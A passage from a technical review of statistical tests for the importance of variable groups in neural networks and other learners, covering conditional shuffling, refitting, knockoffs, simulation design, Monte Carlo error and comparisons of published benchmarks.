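If the analyst uses least squares without a penalty and the same data throughout, the test can reject too often. An irrelevant input always has some chance correlation with the outcome, which gives the input a small weight in the predictive model and the outcome a small weight in the second imputation. These weights have the same sign, so the second imputation has a slightly lower loss. In a large-sample calculation with normal variables, a one-sided Wilcoxon test at the 5% level then has a type-I error rate of about 14% for one irrelevant input and nearly 60% for a group of ten independent ones. A penalty that sets the outcome's weight to zero would prevent this, and the type-I error rate stayed under control in the paper's own simulations, but the calculation is a reason for caution about extending the method to groups.

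Wen, Ren and Zou (2026), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures*, make no assumption about the distribution of the inputs. They replace an input with a constant in one half of the test data and compare the network's loss there with its loss on the other half. If every input shared the same two halves, the estimates for all irrelevant inputs would be almost identical, so they split the data again at random for each input. This makes the estimates nearly independent. They then apply a threshold like the one for knockoffs. The procedure controls the false discovery rate only in large samples, and only if the network learns fast enough.

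### From single inputs to groups

Most of these methods were developed for single inputs, and they differ in what the analyst must know for the guarantee to hold:

| Method | Result | What must be known exactly | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional randomization test | p-value | Distribution of the group given the other inputs | Covered by the original proof |
| Holdout randomization test | p-value | Same | Covered by the same proof |
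| Group knockoffs | Selected groups | Joint distribution of all inputs | Designed for groups |
| TabPFN test | p-value | Same as for the randomization tests | Tested on single inputs only |
| Semi-knockoffs | p-value or selected inputs | Average of the input given the others, with and without the outcome | Theory for single inputs only |
| Method of Wen and colleagues | Selected inputs | Nothing, but the guarantee needs large samples | Theory for single inputs only |

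The randomization tests are difficult in practice because they require redrawing the whole group jointly. The analyst can draw the first liver marker given the inputs outside the group, the second given those inputs and the newly drawn first marker, and so on. Drawing each marker given the patient's real values of the other markers would be wrong because those values belong to the group being tested, and drawing each marker given only the inputs outside the group would lose the correlations between markers. TabPFN could draw the markers one column at a time, but a group of 50 markers would need 50 predictions in sequence for every redraw, and an error in an early marker would carry over to all the later ones.

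## How simulations measure false positives and power

Most of the guarantees above depend on something the analyst cannot confirm, such as how fast a network learns or how the inputs are distributed. Researchers cannot measure how often a test goes wrong on real data, because they do not know which groups are irrelevant. In a simulation, they write the rule that generates the outcome, so they know the right answer for every group. Morris, White and Crowther (2017), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, stress that such studies are experiments. The results apply to the scenarios simulated and contain random error.

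### The procedure

A simulation of a group test usually works like this:

1. Draw the inputs in correlated blocks and treat each block as a group.
2. Generate the outcome from variables in some of the groups, plus noise.
3. Train the network and compute a p-value for every group.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 many times, with new data and a new network each time.
5. Count the p-values below 5%. Their share among the irrelevant groups estimates the type-I error rate, and their share among the relevant groups estimates power.

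With ten groups, five of them relevant, 100 runs give 500 p-values for relevant groups and 500 for irrelevant ones. If 30 of the p-values for irrelevant groups and 410 of those for relevant groups fall below 5%, the estimated type-I error rate is 6% and the estimated power is 82%.

Step 4 has to include training the network. If researchers redrew only the test data for one trained network, they would learn how often the test rejects for that network, which may be nearly always or nearly never. Random seeds can cause a similar problem. Morris and colleagues warn that some software resets its seed internally. The network would then start from the same weights in every run, and the simulation would understate training noise.

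One way to draw input $j$ in group $g$ is to add three independent standard normal variables: $C$, shared by all inputs; $B_g$, shared only by the inputs in group $g$; and $e_j$, specific to input $j$.

$$x_j = \sqrt{\rho_b}\,C + \sqrt{\rho_w - \rho_b}\,B_g + \sqrt{1-\rho_w}\,e_j$$

Two inputs then have correlation $\rho_w$ if they are in the same group and $\rho_b$ if they are not. If $\rho_w = \rho_b$, the middle term disappears and the groups are arbitrary, since an input is no more correlated with inputs in its own group than with inputs in any other.

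### Why correlation between groups is the hard case

For tests of whole groups, the between-group correlation $\rho_b$ matters most. When an irrelevant group is correlated with relevant groups, the network can use it as a partial substitute for them. High correlation within the irrelevant group does not by itself lead the network to use it. In simulations of single-variable tests, an irrelevant variable in the same block as a relevant one is already a hard case, even if the blocks are independent of each other.

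A bad test can pass a simulation in which all groups are independent. With independent groups, joint shuffling has no bias in a linear model. A marginal test has the right type-I error rate, because a group that is irrelevant given the other inputs is also unrelated to the outcome on its own. Conditional shuffling doesn't need an accurate sampler, because the other inputs contain no information about the group. A test that fails with independent groups is clearly flawed, but one that passes may still fail on the correlated data analysts want to use it on.

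Simulations with real inputs can also be easy tests. Chamma and colleagues generated artificial outcomes from 671 real variables in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Most of the correlations between the variables were low, and joint shuffling kept its false positive rate within the chosen limit.

Correlation between groups also makes relevant groups harder to detect, however good the test is, because it reduces their leave-out importance. Suppose there are ten groups of five variables with $\rho_w = 0.8$, and only one variable in each relevant group affects the outcome. The leave-out importance of a relevant group is then the squared slope times the part of that variable's variance that the other 45 inputs cannot predict. This part is 1.00 when $\rho_b$ is 0, but falls to 0.85, 0.54 and 0.20 when $\rho_b$ is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

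Williamson and colleagues give an example with a yes/no outcome. Withholding one relevant input lowers the best achievable accuracy by 13.6 percentage points when that input is independent of the others, but by only 8.1 points when it has a correlation of 0.7 with an irrelevant input. Withholding both inputs lowers the best achievable accuracy by 13.6 points in either case.

Normally distributed inputs also favour conditional shuffling, because they satisfy additive innovation. A simulation with only such inputs cannot reveal the false positives that arise when a group's spread depends on the other inputs.

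### Choices that decide the result

*Tidy simulation* (2025), a guide to designing simulations, says that the conditions researchers vary are among the most important things to report. For group tests, several of these conditions can change which test performs better.

How well a linear test performs in a simulation depends on how the outcome is generated. If the outcome is a weighted sum of the inputs plus normal noise, it is hard for another test to have more power. If the outcome depends only on products of inputs, and the inputs are jointly normal with mean zero, every slope in the best linear model is zero. A linear test may still reject too often. For $y = x_1x_2$ with independent inputs and almost no noise, the F-test for $x_1$ rejects in about 26% of large datasets, because the errors are more spread out where $x_1$ is far from zero. This rejection rate can look like weak power, but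 it does not grow with the sample size as power would. In tests of single variables, Chamma and colleagues use five kinds of outcome, from purely linear to interactions only.

Researchers often set the noise level by choosing a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the standard deviation of the predictable part of the outcome divided by that of the noise. At ratios of 1, 2 and 4, the best possible R-squared is 0.50, 0.80 and 0.94. With very little noise, almost every suitable test detects every group that matters, so it is hard to compare their power.

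When this ratio is fixed, higher correlation between variables reduces power both by increasing the noise and by leaving less unique information in each group. For example, suppose five variables from different groups each have a variance of 1 and a slope of 1. The variance of their sum is 5 if they are independent and 21 if their pairwise correlations are 0.8, so the noise variance must be 4.2 times as large in the correlated case.

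More data usually increases power, but it can also increase false positives, as it did in Dai and colleagues' simulations of the uncorrected refitting test. A result at one sample size therefore may not hold at larger ones.

Detecting one active variable in a group of five is a different problem from detecting one in a group of 100. A large irrelevant group also contains more variables that a network could use as substitutes for relevant ones.

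In the main benchmark by Chamma and colleagues, a group is relevant if it contains at least one active variable. In another of their experiments, with 100 variables per group, at least 10% of the variables must be active. If the 10% rule is applied literally, a group with five active variables would be classed as irrelevant, and detecting it would count as a false positive even though the conditional null hypothesis is false. The safest design is to put no active variables in irrelevant groups.

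Counting a group as important if it contains at least one active variable has a different weakness. If that variable has a near-copy in another group, a test may correctly find that the group has little leave-out importance, but this result is counted as a missed detection and lowers the test's measured power.

### What each baseline isolates

A type-I error rate can be compared with 5%, but power has no such benchmark. Researchers need other tests for comparison, and the most informative ones differ from the new method in a single respect. For a network tested by conditional shuffling, useful baselines are:

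| Baseline | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|
| Linear F-test on all inputs | The cost or benefit of a flexible model when the question is still conditional |
| Linear test of each group alone | The effect of ignoring the other inputs, when set against the F-test |
| Random forest with conditional shuffling | The effect of the learner |
| Network with joint shuffling | The effect of the testing method |

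The F-test is also useful for checking the simulation code, because its type-I error rate is exactly 5% in a linear design with normal noise. A clearly different result suggests a programming error. But the F-test needs more observations than coefficients, so it can't be used when a design has 1,000 of each.

The marginal linear test checks whether an input is correlated with the output without accounting for the other inputs, so its "false positives" may be real correlations. Suppose $y = x_1 + \text{noise}$, both terms have variance 1, and an irrelevant $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.5 with $x_1$. The correlation between $x_2$ and $y$ is then 0.35, and with 1,000 observations a marginal test detects it practically every time.

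The benchmark by Chamma and colleagues includes the last three baselines but not the F-test on all inputs. Its linear baseline therefore differs from the network both in being linear and in ignoring the other groups. Its leave-group-out refitting uses random forests, so a difference between those results and the network's could come from the learner or from the test. Reporting each learner's accuracy on new data helps separate these explanations.

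All methods should be run on the same simulated datasets, as Morris and colleagues recommend, so that an unusually difficult dataset affects them all. Suppose two tests each detect a group in 80% of 100 runs. The standard error of the difference in power is 5.7 percentage points if the tests use separate datasets, but 2.4 points if they share datasets and disagree on 6% of them.

### Ranking is not calibration

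Many benchmarks report the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The ROC curve plots the share of relevant groups detected against the share of irrelevant groups declared relevant, as the p-value cut-off rises from 0 to 1. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant group has a smaller p-value than a randomly chosen irrelevant one, with ties counted as one half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. It can also be computed from importance scores, so benchmarks can include methods that don't produce p-values.

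The AUC depends only on the order of the p-values, so it doesn't measure whether a test controls its type-I error rate. Suppose a test gives every relevant group a p-value of 0.0001 and every irrelevant group one between 0.01 and 0.04. The AUC is a perfect 1, but the type-I error rate at the 5% level is 100%. P-values drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 are valid, but their expected AUC is only 0.5. In one of the single-variable simulations by Chamma and colleagues, joint and conditional shuffling had nearly identical AUCs, although only conditional shuffling controlled the type-I error rate when correlations were high.

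### When power is comparable

Morris and colleagues advise caution in interpreting the power of a test that does not control its type-I error rate. Suppose a correct one-sided test has a statistic that averages 0 for irrelevant groups and 2 for relevant ones, with a standard deviation of 1. Its power at the 5% level is 64%. A second test that uses the same estimate, but a standard error that is too small by a factor of 1.5, has a power of 82% and a type-I error rate of 14%. The second test uses no additional information from the data, and its power is higher only because its threshold for rejection is in effect lower.

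In a simulation, researchers can correct for this by choosing the cut-off at which exactly 5% of the irrelevant groups are significant. Both tests then have a power of 64%. But this correction doesn't make the second test usable on real data, because the analyst doesn't know which groups are irrelevant and so can't find the right cut-off. A fair comparison of usable tests includes only those with a type-I error rate of at most 5%. A test with a rate of 1% qualifies, but its stricter cut-off lowers its power.

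### Checking the whole distribution of p-values

An error rate of 5% at the 5% level shows that a test is calibrated at that level only. For irrelevant groups, an exactly calibrated continuous p-value is uniformly distributed, so 1% of p-values fall below 0.01 and 20% below 0.2. To check this, researchers sort the $m$ p-values from irrelevant groups and plot the $k$-th smallest against $k/(m+1)$. Points near the diagonal indicate good calibration. Points below it mean that the p-values are too small, and points above it mean that the test is conservative. Tests based on counts or a limited number of redraws can produce only certain p-values, so their plots have steps.

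Chamma and colleagues plot the p-values of one randomly chosen irrelevant variable. This avoids mixing dependent p-values from the same dataset, but it yields only 100 values from 100 runs. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the observed and uniform cumulative distributions. With 100 values, it rejects uniformity at the 5% level only if that gap is at least about 13 percentage points.

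The smallest p-values are the hardest to check and often the most important. An analyst who corrects for 50 groups needs p-values below 0.001. If a valid test produces 500 p-values for irrelevant groups, on average only 0.5 of them will be below that threshold, so a simulation of this size provides almost no information about calibration in that range.

Averaging error rates over groups can also hide problems. If one irrelevant group correlates with a relevant group and has an error rate of 20%, while four other irrelevant groups have rates of 1.25%, the average is 5%. Separate plots and error rates for each group would show the problem.

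### How precise an estimated error rate is

*SimEngine* (2024), a paper on a simulation package, describes Monte Carlo error as the uncertainty that comes from using a finite number of runs. If the true rejection rate is $r$ and a simulation contains $m$ independent tests, the standard error of the estimated rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{m}}.$$

With 100 runs, five irrelevant groups and a false positive rate of 5%, the standard error of the estimated rate is $\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95/500} = 0.010$ if all 500 tests are independent. But the five tests in a run share a dataset and usually a network, so a badly fitted network may produce several false positives at once. If the five tests in a run always reject together, the simulation contains only 100 independent results and the standard error is 0.022. More generally, if the rejections of any two groups in a run have correlation $c$, the standard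 error under independence is multiplied by $\sqrt{1+4c}$.

Dependence between tests in the same run matters for borderline results. An observed error rate of 8% is three standard errors above 5% if the tests are independent, but only 1.4 if tests in the same run always give the same result. To avoid assuming either case, researchers can compute the share of false positives in each of the 100 runs. The standard deviation of these shares, divided by 10, is a standard error that accounts for the dependence.

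To estimate a rate near 5% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes

$$m = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}{0.01^2} \approx 1{,}800$$

independent tests. With five irrelevant groups per run, that means about 365 runs if the tests are independent and 1,800 if they always agree. For leave-group-out refitting with ten groups and five folds, each run trains 55 networks, so the total is between 20,000 and 100,000. Conditional shuffling with two folds needs between 730 and 3,700.

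Simulations with networks are often small, partly because they take so long to run, but researchers can still report how uncertain their results are. *Utility-based optimization of Fujikawa's basket trial design* (2024), a protocol for comparing clinical-trial designs, states in advance that 1,000 runs give a Monte Carlo standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points and accepts this because the runs take so long. But of 100 medical-statistics articles with simulations that Morris and colleagues reviewed, 93 did not mention Monte Carlo standard errors.

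## What simulations found for networks, random forests and linear models

Chamma and colleagues ran the main benchmark for tests of whole groups. They simulated 1,000 observations of 50 normally distributed inputs in ten groups of five. The correlation between inputs was 0.8 within groups and 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 between groups. The outcome was a weighted sum of five inputs, one from each of the first five groups, plus normally distributed noise. The weights were picked at random from ±3, ±2, ±1 and ±0.5. They ran each setting 100 times.

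Conditional shuffling with a network (BCPI) kept its type-I error rate at the intended 5% for all four between-group correlations, but joint shuffling with a network did not when the groups were strongly correlated. Both tests used the same learner, so the difference must come from the shuffling. Conditional shuffling with a random forest did better than joint shuffling with a network, but its error rate stayed somewhat above 5% at strong correlations. The rates, which the paper shows in charts, have a Monte Carlo standard error of between one and two percentage points, so a small excess for the forest could be chance.

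The methods differed less in how well they ranked the groups. Refitting and joint shuffling with random forests had AUCs about as high as conditional shuffling did. Two other forest methods, training a forest on a single group and shuffling every input outside the group, got worse as the correlation between groups rose. Both measure what a group can predict by itself, and an irrelevant group can predict a lot if it correlates with relevant ones. Grouped SAGE, which averages a group's contribution over many combinations of the other groups, had a mean AUC of about 0.95 at low correlations and 0.76 at high ones.

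Linear regressions on one group at a time produced the worst ranking. Even with a between-group correlation of 0.2, a test based on them would classify roughly 70% of the irrelevant groups as relevant, so its high power in this benchmark means little.

### What a linear outcome can show

On new data, the network reached an R-squared of about 0.95 and the forest about 0.8, so the forest left about four times as much variance unexplained. This is expected, because the true function was linear and a forest approximates a sloping line with steps. The benchmark did not include an ordinary linear regression on all 50 inputs, which has exactly the right form for a linear function.

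The network test could hardly have outperformed an F-test based on that regression. The network's R-squared implies that noise made up at most about 5% of the outcome's variance. With that little noise, a typical set of weights and a between-group correlation of 0.8, the F-test would detect a group more than 99% of the time, even if the group's only active input had a weight of 0.5. The benchmark is good evidence that the network test can be calibrated, but it gives no reason to prefer a network to linear regression.

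In a harder version of the simulation, reported in the supplement, Chamma and colleagues added products of pairs of inputs to the outcome. Conditional shuffling with a network again controlled the type-I error rate and ranked the groups better than all the alternatives. The random forest version did almost as well but slightly worse at high correlations, which they attribute to less accurate predictions. The linear test of single groups still had high power, probably because the relevant inputs kept their linear effects. A design with only products would have been a better test of what a network adds, but they used one only in their benchmark for single variables.

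### Larger groups

A second experiment had 1,000 observations and 1,000 inputs, too many inputs for an F-test. Each of the ten groups probably had 100 variables, the number given in the paper's text. The caption of the main figure gives ten per group, which would make only 100 inputs in total.

Internal stacking roughly halved the computing time here, with little effect on the AUC, the type-I error rate or power. The saving was larger for groups of 100 than for groups of five. Error control also held when the groups differed in size.

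The correlation in this experiment was 0.8 both within and between groups, so the groups were arbitrary and the experiment provides little evidence about whether natural groups help.

The p-values for an irrelevant variable were slightly too large under conditional shuffling, which makes the test slightly conservative. They were badly calibrated under joint shuffling. Internal stacking slightly improved error control under joint shuffling but did not fix it.

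### The benchmark for single variables

An earlier benchmark by Chamma and colleagues tested inputs one at a time but covered more methods and more kinds of outcome. Its first experiment had only 300 observations of 100 inputs, grouped in ten independent blocks. The outcome combined a linear term, a logarithm and a product. As the correlation within blocks rose, PermFIT, the test based on joint shuffling, lost control of its type-I error rate, while conditional shuffling kept it at 5%. PermFIT also detected more of the relevant inputs at high correlations, as any test that rejects too easily would.

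In the second experiment, the correlation within blocks was 0.8 and the number of observations rose from 100 to 1,000. There were five kinds of outcome: yes/no, linear, linear with negative values set to zero, products only, and linear terms plus products. Only conditional shuffling controlled the error rate for all five. A further simulation with 10,000 observations gave the same result, so adding data did not correct the error rate of joint shuffling. This agrees with the theory for linear models, in which the bias and the standard error shrink together.

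The third experiment compared nine tests on the same five outcomes, with 1,000 observations and 50 inputs:

| Test | Learner | Type-I error control | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional shuffling | Network | Reliable | High |
| PermFIT (joint shuffling) | Network | Unreliable | High |
| LazyVI | Network | Unreliable | Low |
| Conditional shuffling | Random forest | Reliable | Low |
| Refitting (LOCO) | Random forest | Reliable | Low |
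| Replacement by knockoffs | Random forest | Reliable | Low |
| Conditional importance built into the forest | Random forest | Unreliable | High |
| Distilled randomization test | Sparse linear model | Reliable | High only without interactions |
| Separate test of each input | Linear regression | Unreliable | High only without interactions |

The linear methods missed interactions, as theory predicts. The distilled test also controlled its error rate, so it is still attractive if the analyst has good reason to expect linear effects.

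LazyVI's results are harder to interpret. It ranked the inputs almost as well as the two shuffling tests did with networks, but its power was low and its error control unreliable. Gao and colleagues found good coverage in their simulation with independent inputs, whereas here each input had a correlation of 0.8 with four others. Good coverage for a relevant input is also weak evidence of how a test behaves when the true importance is zero.

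### How much of the difference comes from the learner

The low power of refitting in this table may be due to the random forest that LOCO used rather than to refitting itself. The other two tests with reliable error control but low power also used a random forest. In a supplementary experiment with 1,000 observations and 50 inputs, Chamma and colleagues applied refitting with their own network. Like conditional shuffling, it achieved a high AUC and controlled the type-I error rate, but it took much longer.

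Uneven tuning may have widened the gap between learners, at least for outcomes without strong interactions. Chamma and colleagues used the original software for every method, but they tuned their network's learning rate and penalties on part of the data and did not tune the forest methods.

The forest version of conditional shuffling had low power for single variables but did well in the group benchmark. One reason may be that a group can contain more information that isn't already in the other inputs. With a correlation of 0.8 in blocks of five, a single input keeps only about a quarter of its variance once the other four are known, while a relevant group that is independent of the other groups keeps all of it. That advantage disappears when the correlation between groups is also 0.8, so it can't be the whole explanation. The group benchmark also had only five active inputs, compared with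 20 nonzero coefficients in the single-variable benchmark, so each active input accounted for more of the outcome.

The results of conditional shuffling also depend on the model that predicts the tested input from the others. When Chamma and colleagues used a random forest for this and limited its trees to a depth of one or two, the test no longer controlled its type-I error rate. Deeper trees made the test more conservative. Chamma and colleagues therefore choose the depth by cross-validation. An analyst who picks a very simple model to save time could end up with a test close to joint shuffling.

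In the semi-artificial data from the UK Biobank, both kinds of shuffling controlled the error rate. Conditional shuffling had higher power and AUC, so its extra protection did not reduce either one, at least in that design.

### Computing time

Conditional shuffling was only slightly slower than joint shuffling in these experiments, while refitting with a network was far slower than either. In the group benchmark, with two folds and ten groups, refitting would require training 22 networks per dataset and shuffling would require two.

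Which method is faster can depend on the learner. With 50 inputs, refitting with random forests was faster than conditional shuffling with a network, perhaps because the network took time to tune. An analyst should therefore compare the two methods with the same learner, as the supplementary experiment did.

### Refitting with and without cross-fitting

Williamson and colleagues simulated a yes/no outcome that depended on two independent inputs, with 1,000 datasets at each sample size from 100 to 4,000. They estimated leave-out importance with four learners: the correct regression model, a smooth additive model, a random forest, and a Super Learner, which is a weighted average of several learners. Without cross-fitting, the confidence intervals based on forests had very poor coverage. When they measured importance by AUC, these intervals contained the true value less than half the time at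 every sample size, and sometimes never. With five-fold cross-fitting, coverage approached 95% as the sample size grew. Cross-fitting made little difference for the correct regression model.

The simulations of false positives added two irrelevant inputs and evaluated the full and reduced models on separate observations. When importance was measured by accuracy, the cross-fitted tests kept their type-I error rate at 5%, while the tests without cross-fitting rejected too often. When importance was measured by AUC, the tests without cross-fitting did not reject too often in these simulations. But the standard error also needs cross-fitting. Combining a cross-fitted estimate from a forest with a standard error computed without cross-fitting made the type-I error rate far too high.

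The split test had high power at every sample size, but the task was easy. Withholding the stronger input lowers the best achievable accuracy by 23.6 percentage points. If both models reached their best achievable accuracy, the test would detect that loss more than 90% of the time with just 100 observations, 50 for each model.

Williamson and colleagues also tried 50, 100 and 200 inputs. With 500 observations, the confidence intervals for relevant inputs contained the true value too rarely, and the problem got worse as they added inputs. With 3,000 observations, it largely disappeared. They also ran a version where each relevant input was correlated with an irrelevant one. In small samples, testing the two as a pair worked better than testing the relevant input alone, but the advantage shrank with more data.

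### Split refitting in harder settings

Reyero Lobo and colleagues judged split refitting much less favourably. They ran a linear simulation 100 times with 100 normal inputs. Neighbouring inputs had a correlation of 0.6, and the correlation faded with distance. A quarter of the inputs had a slope of 1 and the rest were irrelevant. All the fitted models were linear. Split refitting had little power and controlled its type-I error rate only in large samples. Conditional shuffling with a single redraw had the most power among the tests that controlled this error rate.

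The design explains most of the loss of power. Suppose the predictable part of the outcome has twice the variance of the noise. The noise variance is then about 22, while the leave-out importance of a relevant input is only about 0.47. With perfectly fitted models and a one-sided test at the 5% level, a 50% chance of detecting that input takes roughly these numbers of test observations:

| Comparison | Test observations needed |
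|---|---|
| Full and reduced models on separate observations | 46,000 |
| Full and reduced models on the same observations | 500 |
| Conditional shuffling with one redraw | 250 |

The second and third figures would be higher if they included the repairs for the vanishing standard error. Even so, the calculation shows how Williamson and colleagues could find high power and Reyero Lobo and colleagues very little, with both results being correct. The first simulation had a very large effect to detect, while the second had many small ones. Most questions about groups of biomarkers are probably closer to the second.

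The calculation may also explain why one redraw gave more power than many. With one redraw, the average loss difference is twice as large as with refitting, but its standard deviation is only about 1.4 times as large when the input's effect is small compared with the noise. Reyero Lobo and colleagues attribute the higher power to double robustness, and both explanations may be right.

The reason split refitting had too many false positives is less clear. Using separate observations prevents the standard error from vanishing, but it does not remove the difference between the two models' own errors. A second setting used refitted gradient-boosting models, with 50 inputs and a third-degree polynomial as the outcome. The irrelevant inputs then had clearly nonzero estimated importance, and split refitting failed altogether to control its error rate. Williamson and colleagues' simulations with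 many inputs used a Super Learner, and at most two pairs of those inputs were correlated.

### Which repairs worked

Reyero Lobo and colleagues also compared terms that raise the threshold for significance. In the linear setting, conditional shuffling without any added term rejected too often. A term of order $1/n^2$ was too small, but a term of order $1/n$ was enough. Estimating the standard error by resampling the test observations gave more power than the usual formula.

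In the polynomial setting, which had 30 runs, even the term of order $1/n$ no longer controlled the error rate with a resampled standard error. The larger term of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ controlled it for conditional shuffling, but produced no false positives, so it reduced power more than necessary. For ordinary refitting, the error rate stayed slightly above 5% even with this largest term. An analyst can't choose the right term from the data, because the same term was adequate for one outcome and too small for the other.

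The Wilcoxon test avoids this choice. Reyero Lobo and colleagues tried it on real datasets with an added artificial irrelevant input, built from the real inputs plus noise. In data on 569 breast tumours, with 30 measurements each, the Wilcoxon test with conditional shuffling controlled the error rate for the artificial input and selected more real inputs than any other valid test. Adding a term of order $1/n$ to the threshold was so cautious that it led to no discoveries. The ordinary standard-error tests, with either refitting or conditional shuffling, gave too many false positives for the artificial input. The researchers found similar results in red wine data, and they report the same pattern for the other datasets and learners they tried, including neural networks.

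This is the most encouraging result for the Wilcoxon test, since real inputs rarely follow a normal distribution. But each dataset had only one artificial input, and nobody knows how many of the selected real inputs were relevant. The experiments also tested only individual inputs, not groups.

### Conflicting results on uncorrected tests

Conditional shuffling without a repair kept its type-I error rate at 5% in the benchmarks by Chamma and colleagues but not in the simulations by Reyero Lobo and colleagues. Reyero Lobo and colleagues attribute this failure to vanishing variance, but other differences between the two studies could also have affected the error rate. Chamma and colleagues predicted the tested input with a tuned forest, and their own experiment showed that deep trees make the test conservative. Reyero Lobo and colleagues used linear models, which do not have this effect. With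 100 inputs, linear models can also be inaccurate in small samples. A rough calculation for least squares gives a type-I error rate above 10% with 200 training and 200 test observations, but only about 7% with 500 of each. The cause remains uncertain because no published comparison has varied the learner, the sampler and the sample size separately.

Simulations also conflict on refitting without a repair. Refitting with a network controlled the error rate with 1,000 observations in the simulation by Chamma and colleagues, but in the one by Dai and colleagues the rate was already too high with 2,000 observations and kept rising with more data. Sample size may explain the difference, in which case the result with 1,000 observations may not hold for a hospital with 10,000 patients.

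A third pair of results only appears to conflict. Reyero Lobo and colleagues found that joint shuffling gave irrelevant inputs an average importance of practically zero in a simulation with interactions, while PermFIT had too many false positives in the benchmarks by Chamma and colleagues. Reyero Lobo and colleagues looked at the size of the importance rather than p-values, and an importance too small to see in a chart can still be several standard errors from zero.

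Some of these findings come from few repetitions. Reyero Lobo and colleagues state in the main text that they ran every simulation at least 50 times, but according to the appendix, some had 30 runs and one had ten. For one of the 30-run experiments, they describe the AUCs of refitting and conditional shuffling as similar in the text, but describe conditional shuffling as better in the caption.

### Overlapping groups and newer tests

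Of the simulations that tested groups, Zhao and Williamson's had the most runs, with 500 datasets and overlapping groups. The results were reassuring for both refitting and the minipatch method, but both had 100% power, so the results don't show which is better. The models were also lassos rather than networks. Across their simulations, the two methods agreed most closely when the learner suited the way the outcome was generated.

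The evidence on the newest tests is more limited. The simulations in which Semi-knockoffs controlled the type-I error rate tested only single inputs. The 10% error rate in Salem's TabPFN simulation comes from two rejections in 20 tests, and a valid test would produce two or more rejections in 20 about 26% of the time.

### Who ran the benchmarks

In nearly all of these studies, researchers tested their own method against its competitors. Chamma and colleagues developed the conditional shuffling test that performed best in both of their benchmarks. Reyero Lobo and colleagues proposed the versions of it that performed best in theirs, and Williamson and colleagues designed the split refitting test that worked well in their simulations but badly in other people's. This pattern can arise without bad faith, because researchers know how to tune their own method and naturally choose settings where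 the problem it solves is severe.

Results that go against the interests of the people who report them deserve extra weight. Reyero Lobo and colleagues found that their own correction of order $1/n^2$ failed. They also found that uncorrected conditional shuffling rejects too often, and one of them, Bertrand Thirion, helped develop that method as a co-author of both papers by Chamma and colleagues.

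## What tests on real data have found, and how groups are chosen

A simulation's design specifies the groups, but on real data the analyst has to choose them, and different choices can lead to different conclusions about the same variables.

### Groups from prior knowledge

The usual choice is to put variables of the same kind together. Chamma and colleagues tested 16 such groups for predicting the age of 8,357 people in the UK Biobank. They took the groups from an earlier study of the same data:

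| Group | Variables |
|---|---|
| Connectivity between brain regions | 1,485 |
| Nine measures of how water diffuses in brain tissue | 48 in each of nine groups |
| Brain structure | 157 |
| Lifestyle | 45 |
| Mental health | 25 |
| Early life | 8 |
| Education | 2 |
| Demographics | 1 |

If the 48 diffusion values stand for 48 brain regions, the same variables could instead form 48 groups of nine, one for each region. A hospital could group by measure to learn whether a certain type of scan analysis is worth the effort, while a neuroscientist could group by region to learn which parts of the brain carry information about age.

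Groups defined by measure overlap with groups defined by region. Adding variables to a group can never lower its leave-out importance, so one relevant variable makes both its measure and its region relevant. Two significant groups may therefore reflect a single variable. Testing each group again without the shared variables can show whether its other variables matter.

### Groups from clustering

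Without prior knowledge, the analyst can group inputs by their correlations. In hierarchical clustering, every variable starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. The distance between two variables might be 1 minus the absolute value of their correlation. The merges form a tree, which the analyst cuts at some distance to get groups. With average distances and a cut at 0.3, for example, two clusters merge only if the absolute correlations between their variables average at least 0.7.

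Clustering keeps near-duplicate variables in the same group, which grouping by prior knowledge may not do. But Chamma and colleagues warn that clusters can mix different kinds of variables, which makes a significant result hard to interpret. They also advise clustering before splitting a categorical variable into yes/no columns, presumably so that its columns stay in one group.

Williamson and colleagues also suggest clustering, but note that researchers still need to work out how to keep the later tests valid. The F-test stays exact if the analyst clusters the inputs without looking at the outcome, because its guarantee holds for any fixed set of inputs. The conditional randomization test loses its exact guarantee even then, because the redrawn values might have led to different clusters. Using separate observations to choose the clusters avoids the problem for both tests, and these observations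 don't need outcomes.

### When the outcome guides the grouping

Using the outcome to form groups is much more dangerous. Suppose 100 independent inputs are all unrelated to the outcome. An analyst picks the ten most strongly correlated with the outcome in the sample and tests them as a group on the same data. In a large sample, the joint test statistic for ten irrelevant inputs chosen without using the outcome averages 10, and the test rejects when the statistic exceeds 18.3. For the ten selected inputs, the statistic averages about 44, so the test nearly always rejects.

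If the analyst instead selects the ten inputs using one half of the data and tests them on the other half, the average returns to 10 and the type-I error rate to 5%. The same split is necessary when the analyst uses the outcome in less obvious ways, such as trying several groupings and keeping the one with the smallest p-values.

### When the signal does not follow the groups

Chamma and colleagues point out that inference can be poor if important variables are spread over all the groups. Even a perfect test would then show only that every group matters.

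Grouping can also hide a single strong variable. Take 500 independent inputs in ten groups of 50, and a large-sample linear test with a correction for the number of tests (500 for single inputs, ten for groups). A variable's strength here is the average of its own z-statistic:

| Signal in the group | Chance that the group test detects it | Chance that at least one single-variable test detects it |
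|---|---|---|
| One variable of strength 3 | 5% | 19% |
| All 50 variables, strength 1 each | 89% | 9% |

The group test adds up the evidence from all 50 variables, which helps if many of them contribute. If only one does, the other 49 add noise. Correlation among the variables makes the group test more useful by comparison, because it weakens the single-variable tests.

### Checking which variables belong together

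An analyst can check candidate groups before testing them by looking at how well the inputs predict each other. *LUCID* (Wang, Katta and colleagues, 2026) estimates the distribution of a variable given the other inputs and compares it with the variable's overall distribution. If the two look alike, the other inputs hardly predict the variable. In 8,645 hours of bicycle rental data, the likely temperatures changed a lot with the season, while the other inputs hardly predicted the hour of the day.

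They then score each variable by how much a trained model's prediction changes when they redraw that variable from its conditional distribution, and they score whole groups the same way. During the day, the joint score of temperature, humidity and season was well above the sum of their separate scores. The gap was nearly as large for temperature and season alone, but much smaller for humidity paired with either of them. Testing temperature and season separately would therefore undervalue them, so they belong in one group.

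Wang and colleagues compute these scores for individual predictions and do not turn them into p-values. The gap can also fail to show that two variables are useful only together. For example, if a model predicts the product of two independent standard normal variables, each variable has an average score of 2, and so does the pair, so the joint score is only half the sum of the individual scores.

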